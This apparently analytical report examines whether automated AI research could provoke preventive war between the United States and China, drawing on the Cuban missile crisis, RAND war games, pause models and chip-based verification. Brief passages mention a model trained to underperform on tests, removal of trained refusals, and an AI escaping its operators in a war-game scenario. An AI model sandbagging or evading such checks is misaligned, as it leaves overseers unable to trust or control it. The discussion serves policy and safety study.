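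The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best evidence that a nuclear power will risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. The Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, which was a quick way to put more within range. Kennedy learned about them on 16 October. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that day that they changed the strategic balance "not at all", though he reported that the military chiefs disagreed. Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles would have appeared to change the balance, and that appearances contribute to reality. He later put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

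The United States therefore accepted a large risk of nuclear war over a shift that its own defence secretary considered militarily unimportant. This supports the argument that a rival's beliefs about AI could be dangerous even if no decisive advantage was coming, and weakens the assumption that a government would want strong evidence before taking such a risk.

But Kennedy did not attack. The general in charge of the planned air strike told him that even in the best conditions it would probably not destroy all the known missiles. It would also miss missiles that had not been found, and Soviet troops on the island had dozens of shorter-range nuclear weapons that Washington had not detected. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev and left him time to back down. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and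 a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis would be hard to copy for AI research. Kennedy objected to missiles in Cuba, and American aircraft could photograph them leaving on the decks of ships. A laboratory that had found a better training method could not remove it in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be for whoever was ahead to shut down specific data centres, which a rival could at least observe by satellite.

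### War games about a rival's AI

Since the historical cases involve reactors and missiles, researchers have started to run games in which players face a rival's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces one called Breakwater. RAND uses it to study when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The results come from early plays, and RAND presents them as initial observations and hypotheses.

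An earlier RAND exercise put its players in a position close to that of a trailing state. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of the exercise, describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in an emergency. In the scenario, they learned that China had built an AI system, code-named LING MAO, that automated much of software engineering. American spies then began losing access to Chinese networks because the system was patching weaknesses in them at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone networks.

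Many players wanted to escalate. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for exploiting their remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several talked in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms, because that access was a weapon and the rival's AI was destroying it day by day. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought that this could justify the risk of retaliation. The account contains no proposal to bomb anything, which fits the earlier comparison of covert sabotage with air strikes.

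The players also did not know how capable the Chinese system was, how advanced comparable American models were, or whether China had ordered the attacks. An AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might have been exploiting the confusion. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the statistical study, argues in a collection with colleagues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because states are more likely to miscalculate then. These sessions suggest that ambiguity does not necessarily make people cautious.

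*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, in which players again advised the president. In the first turn, they heard that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and they worried about falling behind. In the second, they heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support, and they had to decide what to do with a lead.

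The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected whoever reached it first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Since everyone had the same briefing, the differences must have come largely from the players' existing beliefs.

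The oldest of these games is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players use cards and dice and take the roles of government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the games support the worry that competition will push players into adopting unsafe technology.

In a smaller, informal game, the players gave China a competent government that considered both American dominance and an AI catastrophe unacceptable, much like the frightened trailing state in the theory. China could not get the United States to agree to a pause, because the Americans had more chips and more international influence, and the AI systems ended up in control. In an earlier game with a similarly worried American government, the players agreed on a pause. Two games prove little, but they illustrate why a trailing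 state may find it harder than a leader to get the deal it wants.

Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that when a threat works, nothing happens, and nobody can tell whether the other side had planned to attack. In a game, researchers can observe what is usually missing from the historical record, such as a player preparing an attack, receiving a threat and changing course. Their game, Tantalus, combines cyber, nuclear and conventional operations for this purpose. They also use games as experiments, collecting large amounts of data from many human players. Six sessions of a RAND scenario are too few for that. Those sessions can show which arguments come up, but not how often a real government would accept them.

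*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses recent experiments that put language models into simulated nuclear crises and led to headlines about bloodthirsty AI. A frightened cabinet may not behave as the models did. The RAND exercises had human players, and their most useful result is probably the reasoning of the players who wanted to act before their access disappeared. Much of that reasoning came from the scenario, though, because its designers had decided that the access would disappear.

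A game also can't make its players afraid of dying, and it may end before they have time to change their minds. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. They had almost a week before they had to announce a decision, and in that time Kennedy chose a blockade instead. A game that lasted one afternoon would have recorded the air strike as their choice.

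## Whether parity, openness or a slower pace could make automated research stabilizing

Most proposals for making automated research less dangerous try to give governments more time to think, as Kennedy had in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, or less to fear.

Automated research would be stabilizing if neither state could gain by attacking first and neither had to fear a sudden decisive disadvantage. Even if a leader hid its laboratories so well that attacking them would be pointless, its rival might still expect to lose its deterrent within a year. The rival might then put its missiles on higher alert or let officers launch on warning of an attack, which would make accidental war more likely.

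The argument that automated research creates pressure to attack has four links, and each is a place to intervene.

| Link | What would weaken it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The loop widens a lead | A weaker or slower loop | A pause, limits on training |
| The lead becomes decisive | A lead that never becomes decisive | Equal access to AI, forces that survive a first strike |
| The rival sees it coming | A clearer view of what is happening | Inspections, a channel for reporting incidents |
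| The rival prefers to attack | Lower stakes | Shared benefits, promises of restraint |

Greater openness helps only if what it reveals is reassuring. A rival that learned the leader's automated research had stalled would relax, but one that learned it was running at ten times last year's pace might decide to act.

Lower stakes help in either case. In the earlier example, a trailing state that stood to lose 100 attacked once it was more than 60 per cent sure of being dominated. If shared benefits cut that loss to 50, the state would not attack even if it were certain of being dominated, because an attack with an even chance of working would reduce its expected loss by at most 25, less than the 30 it would lose by attacking.

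### Keeping two states level

If two states had equally good AI, neither could use it to dominate the other. They could try to stay equal by sharing the leader's models or by running the same number of chips.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how a leading state could share its model with a trailing one. The model would run on locked chips in the trailing state, which could use it privately. The leader could not withdraw it, and nobody could copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. A more ambitious approach would merge the two states' efforts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper with seven possible strategies for the United States, one of which is a consortium that includes China and develops superintelligence jointly, with pooled computing and shared governance.

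The best argument for sharing models is that it directly addresses the trailing state's fear. With the leader's model, that state could search its own military networks for weaknesses the leader might find, and it would have less reason to steal the model or bomb the building that housed it.

But access to today's model does not guarantee access to the next one. Laboratories keep their newest systems for internal use, and those systems would do the automated AI research. The leader's safeguards might also stop the model from doing weapons research, including research a frightened state would want for hiding its submarines.

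Matching chips has a different problem, because a small error can grow. Suppose two states start with the same software and agree to run the same number of chips, but a miscount or a slow factory leaves one 5 or 10 per cent short. The table shows how many times better the software of the state with more chips is after 18 months. It uses the growth equation from earlier, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling of six months for that state.

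| λ − β | Rival 5 per cent short of chips | Rival 10 per cent short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.86 | 2.97 |
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| −0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

If the feedback from better AI to faster AI research makes progress accelerate, a 10 per cent shortage of chips becomes a threefold gap in software, even if nobody cheats. The same shortage hardly matters if progress slows down instead. Parity is therefore easiest to keep when the feedback is weak, which is also when a trailing state has least to fear.

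Pooling software would solve this. If the two states in the top row merged their improvements every month, a 5 per cent shortage of chips would never lead to a gap of more than about 4 per cent during the 18 months. But each would have to continue giving its best methods to its main rival, and whichever stopped first would keep what it had already received. That would require far more trust than two nuclear powers have ever shown each other over weapons research.

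### Chips that enforce an agreement

States would not need to trust each other as much if they could check whether others were keeping an agreement. Petrie and colleagues propose building such a check into AI chips. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs and signs statements about them. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a laboratory had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

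The same device could enforce rules as well as report on them. It could cap the computing used for any one model, stop a training run when the model passed an agreed score on a test, or block a large run until several states had approved it. Petrie and colleagues suggest this last rule for cases where a feedback loop might otherwise provoke a rival into military action. A trailing state that could veto the leader's next large run would have little reason to bomb the data centre.

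However, a cap on training computing would not stop the software loop from getting more out of the same chips. If software efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory under the same cap can train a model as if it had three times the computing. A cap on single training runs would also leave a laboratory free to use its other chips to run automated researchers. The states would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how fast software was improving, which is what they know least about.

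Testing models would be more direct, but its value depends on the quality of the tests. A laboratory could train a model to do badly on purpose, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that anyone could list in advance every ability that might threaten another state.

The technology is not ready either. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. In April 2025 the nearest commercial equivalent, Nvidia's confidential computing, did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which all large training runs require. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that research would reach ten times its starting pace about 17 months after full automation. That is too little time to redesign and replace a country's AI chips, so the devices would have to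 be in place before anyone knew whether the loop was dangerous.

Each state would also have to believe that the other had not put a secret weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the American National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the states could design the device jointly and openly, or that each could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. They guess that using two processors might raise the cost of the security from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

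Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 such devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and with a single device it is 0.1 per cent. That is tolerable for a rule against secret training runs, which would take a large number of compromised chips. It is much worse for protecting a shared model, because one compromised device might be enough to steal it. (Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, resident inspectors and random allocation of devices to customers, so that a cheater could not easily buy back its own bad batch.)

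The states would also need to account for the chips they already own, which lack such a device, and for any made in secret.

A less obvious danger is that the devices might need regular approval to keep working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop unless it received an update every three months or so, which would keep its security current. Whoever could block the updates could then shut down the other side's AI without using force, and might be tempted to do so in a crisis over Taiwan. Aarne and Petrie would have the devices fall back on a basic set of rules if the parties disagreed. Such a fallback seems essential, because otherwise an agreement meant to prevent a first strike would give both sides a new way to launch one.

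### Aiming the research at defence

Automated research could help create a stable balance. The leading state could use its AI researchers to develop quieter submarines, better decoys, command networks that keep working under attack, and the verification tools that an agreement would require. If both states had forces that no one could destroy in a first strike, the trailing state would fear the other's lead in AI much less.

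Some of this would probably work, because AI does best where it can test its answers quickly, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Aarne and Petrie think the guarantee processor's software and logical design suit such proofs, but its physical enclosure does not. Proofs are also useful between rivals because the recipient can check them with its own tools. If a leader gave a trailing state a hardened design for its command network, the trailing state could use it without trusting the leader, provided it built the hardware itself.

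But defensive research also serves offence. To know whether a submarine is quiet, a navy has to build the best detector it can. A team that tests a sealed chip enclosure learns how to open one, and an AI that finds flaws in its own country's software will find many of the same flaws in its rival's. Defence can also look threatening to a rival. In RAND's war game about LING MAO, the first thing that alarmed the American players was a Chinese system repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks, because the repairs cut off their access to those networks.

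One response is to make military AI recognisable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see each state's secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry identifying marks or run on separate hardware. Companies would join to gain government customers and avoid losing markets. This could help a rival judge finished weapons, such as AI-run drones, but it would reveal much less about research. A laboratory looking for better materials for medical scanners may use the same models, chips and staff as one looking for better submarine detectors.

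### Kreps's case for going faster

Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite. She thinks the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence is the most dangerous, and that states would have fewer chances to miscalculate if they moved through it quickly and let each other see roughly how far they had got. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, especially when nobody can tell defence from offence. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union helped to produce repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

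She also expects the technology to help once it exists. She describes artificial general intelligence as a system for prediction and planning that could show a government how its rival was likely to interpret a blockade or a sanction. Different states could run their own systems and agree on common formats for testing them. Even if the systems' forecasts only partly converged, diplomats would have something to work from.

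Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 4 per cent chance that someone attacks by mistake. The total risk is then about 33 per cent over ten years and 18 per cent over five. But faster development may also make each year more dangerous. If halving the period doubled the annual risk to 8 per cent, the total would be 34 per cent, roughly the same as over ten years at 4 per cent.

Powell's work on preventive war suggests that the annual risk would rise. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the trailing state fought when its chance of winning fell in one step, but not when the same loss took eight steps. A faster pace means the loss happens in fewer, larger steps.

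A second problem is that better forecasts would address only one cause of war. They would help if two states would otherwise fight because each misjudged the other's strength, but they would not solve the commitment problem. If both states had excellent forecasts showing that the trailing state would be helpless in three years, an attack might become more likely.

Kreps assumes that states can see each other's benchmark results and the scale of their computing, though not their code. She admits that a state could lose by opening up if its rival did not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Automated research would run on unreleased models, so outside observers would probably see less as progress sped up. Kreps also assumes that artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many people in the laboratories now believe, there are fewer years of uncertainty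 left to preserve.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, objects to the speed itself. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He adds that outside testers often had days or weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. A race between governments would presumably shorten testing further.

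Kreps is probably right that a long, murky approach to powerful AI is dangerous. But most of the benefit she describes comes from openness, and states could also be open while developing AI more slowly.

### When a pause serves both sides

The usual objection to slowing down is that each state would do better by cheating. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who replied that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence. Researchers have recently used three models to examine whether the objection holds.

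*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will certainly reach artificial general intelligence first. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first, and if only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

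Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a country which accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. It gains a quarter of the difference, which is 2. If the shared cost is less than 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is more than 2, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, and a joint slow pace is stable. In general, the condition for a stable slow pace is:

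(gain in the chance of being first) × (value of first − value of second) < shared cost

The shared cost of racing should include the risk of war. If that cost were 1 without war, and racing also brought a 2 per cent chance of a war costing each side 60, the total would rise to 2.2 and the slow pace would become stable. A credible danger of preventive attack could therefore be a reason to slow down. But a joint race also remains stable in this model, however high the cost, because one reckless country is enough to endanger both. With a cost of 3, a country gets 1 if it stays slow while its rival accelerates, and 3 if it accelerates too.

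When Abraham and colleagues let the game run over many rounds, with a fixed chance that the technology arrives in each, the outcome also depends on what countries earn along the way. Suppose the shared cost is 1, so accelerating alone would still gain a country 1 if the technology arrived. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent in each round, a country will stay slow as long as doing so earns it about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent it needs 1 more per round, and at 80 per cent it needs 4. A pause is thus easiest to keep while the technology looks far away and becomes harder to keep as it gets close, and a strong research loop would bring it close quickly.

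*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has two states, but one may be ahead, and racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the state that wins has raced. The payoffs are 1 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely if the winner takes everything, and −K for a catastrophe that ruins both. Racing against a rival that pauses raises an equal state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Neither state has a reason to break a joint pause if:

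K > W × P × (1 − e^(−0.15/u)) / 0.15 − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and u measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The values in the table come from the paper's formulas with W = 1 and u = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | A joint pause is stable if K is above | A joint pause is the only stable outcome if K is above |
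|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Equal states can agree to pause at the lowest value of K, the harm from a catastrophe. But when K is between 1.6 and 8.9, they also have to trust each other, because a joint race is stable too. A moderate gap makes a pause harder to reach. In the bottom row, a leader that feared catastrophe would pause on its own once K passed about 1.4, but the trailing state would keep racing until K reached 3.6, hoping to overtake. A trailing state may therefore break a pause, even though it has the most to fear from the leader's research.

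In the formula, the threshold for a pause also depends heavily on how decisive the lead is. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.5, equal states can pause once K is above 0.3. Uncertainty also makes a pause easier. Doubling u cuts the threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8, because a state that doubts anyone can build superintelligence gains less by rushing. This is awkward for Kreps's proposal to reduce uncertainty, though she means uncertainty about rivals more than about the technology.

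The two models lead to different conclusions about whether a state should pause if its rival won't. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the damage is done once either country accelerates, so there's no point in holding back alone. In the moratorium model, the danger comes only from the winner's methods, so a state that wins despite being careful prevents the catastrophe. Automated research probably lies between the two, since a reckless loser could continue its own project after the race was over. The moratorium paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, lists this possibility among its limitations.

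Neither model lets a state attack the other's programme, which is a serious omission. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes such attacks in a game between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but in the equilibrium of the basic game each sabotages the other. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. The result for repeated play is the opposite of Abraham and colleagues' finding that patience can support a slow pace, so the benefit of repetition depends on what else the players can do to each other.

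In all three models, the shared danger gives governments a reason to pause. A government that worries only about losing to its rival, and not about accidents or war, has no reason to pause unless someone can force it to. Under one of the RAND strategies that Clark summarises, the United States would halt its own development above certain thresholds and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes that continued. Destroying them would slow the loop, but it would also be the kind of attack that a stable balance is supposed to prevent.

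A badly designed pause could also make the eventual jump larger. Suppose two states stop automated research for two years but keep building chips, and each state's stock of chips quadruples. When they resume, each can run four times as many AI researchers. On the accelerating curve used earlier, with λ at 1, the first doubling would take six weeks instead of six months, and the run-up would take five months instead of 20. A pause meant to give states time to adjust would have to cover chips as well as models.

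### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI risks several times in 2026 without agreeing to any slowdown. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held a dialogue on AI, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and their governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the term Trump's officials prefer to "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the dialogue will cover the technology's risks and benefits. The two sides committed to meet again by November.

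The incident channel is more concrete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a channel could help in a case like the LING MAO game, where the players could not tell whether Beijing had ordered the attacks or an AI had escaped its operators, but only if the state that received a message believed it. The channel does not let either side see the other's research, and it does not oblige anyone to stop a dangerous project.

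Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day, but so far they commit neither country to anything. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent added that the presidents had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report,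 compares Bessent's version with the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and notes that nobody has said how much human involvement would be enough. That leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation.

Even a precise rule of this kind would do little to stop a preventive attack, because humans would order it. The rule might still help in a crisis if it kept automated systems from escalating before leaders had time to think.

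American policy on chips works against parity. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the Commerce Department has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced processors in data centres abroad, and Bessent says that Chinese buyers are ordering few of the H200 chips they may still buy. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Bessent as saying of the race, "We must stay ahead." Bessent sees no contradiction between keeping humans in charge of weapons and competing over AI. But a Chinese official weighing the risk of an American breakthrough would learn more from the chip rules than from guardrails that nobody has written yet. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents are expected to meet again in December,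 at the G20 summit in Miami.

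## Whether a leading state can credibly promise restraint

If no agreement keeps the two states level and one pulls far ahead in AI research, the leader could still try to remove its rival's reason to attack. It could promise not to threaten the rival's survival, even if it becomes able to. Liam Patell and Oliver Guest call this restraint, and in *Demonstrating Restraint* they ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. This is an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem, because the rival has to trust the leader to keep its promise once nobody can punish it for breaking it.

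Patell and Guest claim only that other governments might come to think a decisive advantage is possible, not that it is. To the objection that restraint only benefits an adversary, they reply that a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won, and that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win a war.

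### The promise as a game

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell into a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating the rival, or aggressive, in which case it gains a lot. The leader knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds. The game then has three steps:

1. The leader sends a signal, such as a public pledge, which may cost it something.
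2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
3. If the rival waited, the leader gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or does not.

Peace is worth 0 to both. In an example with invented numbers, war costs each side 30, and domination would cost the rival 100 and be worth 50 to an aggressive leader. Let q be the chance, as the rival sees it, that the leader will exploit its advantage. Waiting then costs the rival q × 100 on average, and attacking costs it 30. The rival waits if:

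q × loss from domination ≤ cost of war

Here that means q must be no higher than 30 per cent. With the same loss and cost, the earlier rule for attacking gave a threshold of 60 per cent, because an attack had only an even chance of working. In this game an attack always works, and the leader always gets its decisive advantage if nobody attacks. Both assumptions probably make the rival more willing to attack than a real government would be.

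A rival that already thinks the leader is 80 per cent likely to be restrained will wait even without a signal. The promise matters when the rival is less sure.

### Which costs make a promise believable

Governments often show that they are serious by spending money, as when a state mobilises its army in a crisis. A state that did not care about the outcome would avoid the expense. The same method fails for restraint. Suppose a rival will attack unless the leading state spends 20 on a gesture of good faith, and the leader would lose 30 in a war. A restrained leader would spend up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 80, because avoiding the war also keeps its chance to gain 50. The aggressive leader will therefore match any gesture a restrained one would make, and the rival learns nothing. If the gesture required spending 50, only an aggressive leader would make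 it, so a very extravagant gesture ought to worry the rival.

Patell and Guest use a classification of four kinds of cost that the political scientist Kai Quek worked out for threats.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | None |
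| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | It holds back if the penalty is at least as large as its gain |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third country | It holds back if the deposit is at least as large as its gain |

With a penalty of 40 for exploiting its advantage, the aggressive leader would still gain 10 by doing so. With a penalty of 60 it would lose 10, so it would hold back. Both types of leader would accept the penalty of 60 in advance, because neither expects to incur it. The rival still cannot tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either type would hold back.

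The promise reveals the leader's type in only one case. An aggressive leader might fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. If it feared this more than a war, and the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 80, it would refuse to make the promise. The rival would then know that the leader was aggressive, and would attack.

### Greater power and changing intentions

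First, the leader's economic growth undermines a penalty. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made that economy ten times larger, the same fine would be about 0.3 per cent. A penalty that looks severe when the leader signs may look trivial by the time the leader could break its promise, and the gain from breaking it may also have grown.

The threat of a damaged reputation is an especially weak reason for a leading state to keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state would need their cooperation less. Patell and Guest think a leading state would still lose something by becoming a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals instead, though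 probably too little to make a pledge credible by itself.

Intentions also change. A restrained government can lose an election, or the same people can grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible. The appendix supposes the rival is certain that the leading state is restrained today, but sees a chance p that the leading state will turn aggressive before gaining its advantage. The rival waits only if p is no higher than the cost of war divided by the rival's loss from domination, which is again 30 per cent. If the chance of such a turn were 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would pass 30 per cent in the seventh year.

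This condition applies to a rival that relies on the leader's good character. A penalty of 60 would also deter a restrained leader that later turned aggressive if its gain from domination was still 50, but not if the new government valued domination at 80. Penalties therefore protect against changing intentions better than goodwill does, but the leader has to set them high enough to deter the most ambitious government it might one day have.

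### Pledges, laws and rules for AI systems

Patell and Guest begin with measures that need no new technology, the simplest of which is talking. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent said that the new dialogue with Beijing was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. An aggressive leading state would say the same, so such statements are weak evidence of restraint. Regular meetings are more useful because each new government has to renew its assurances, and the leading state may find out whether its rival believes them before it is too late.

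Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order. American law requires the president to report a use of force within 48 hours and normally to end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves it. But the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations lasting more than a week that involved the armed forces, but it might not have covered an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which could be over in a day and involve no soldiers.

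Covert action is even harder to check, since in some cases the president can tell only eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest stricter deadlines for reporting it and more oversight of secret weapons programmes. They admit that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm the rival they were meant to calm, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were on the way. A Chinese analyst who had studied Libya and Iran would probably not trust the rules much anyway.

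The leader could also write its promise into its AI systems. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they intend a system to behave. These could require the system to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States promised to do in the UN Charter. A system that reliably refused to help dominate another country would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it very hard or impossible for the leader to break its promise, so no penalty is needed to enforce it.

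No developer can yet make a model refuse reliably. Users often get around the rules, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The rival would therefore need to know that the model had the right rules, that nobody had altered it since, and that the leader was not running another model in a secret data centre. The chip devices described earlier could help enforce the rules, but developing them may take several years.

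The wording of such a promise would also cause trouble. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so a model told to respect China's sovereignty might refuse to help defend the island. If Washington made an exception for Taiwan, it would keep the right to use its AI in the most likely war between the United States and China.

Private companies write these specifications, but a foreign government may not distinguish between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A White House promise might do little to reassure Beijing unless the laboratories made it too.

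### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Three more speculative measures would replace trust in the leader with arrangements it could not easily undo. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are unsure whether it should.

One way a leading state could make a promise of restraint credible is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the state forfeits if it breaks the promise. If the deposit had a fixed return date, the leader could wait, collect it and then attack. Computer chips avoid this problem because they could stay in another country indefinitely while the leader used them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. To keep the deposit significant as its economy grew, the leader could add to it over time or hand over things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such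 as treasured historical artefacts.

A dominant state might also take back by force the chips it had deposited. The host could reduce this risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack on the rival, so that the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But chips may be a poor choice of deposit, because the leader needs them most during the research and may be able to do without them once it has built the weapons to disarm its rival.

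The second measure is a weapon that can only defend, which the engineer Eric Drexler called an active shield in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Such a weapon could fire only after verifying that an enemy had attacked. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but these constrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire. An arsenal of active shields would reassure the rival if the rival could confirm that the locks worked and covered most of the leader's weapons, and that neither side could trick them.

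A simpler lock would disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace. It would only have to detect the missile's location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But the missile could not be used to retaliate against that country either, unless the lock opened after an attack, and then the lock would have to determine who started the war.

A more serious problem is that a leading state promising to build only defences could frighten its rival more than one that built nothing. Pimpale's plan for disarming a nuclear rival relies on interceptors to stop the few missiles that survive the first strike. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles would do this job and still meet the definition of an active shield.

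The third measure is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detect that the leader has struck first. Similarly, if a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

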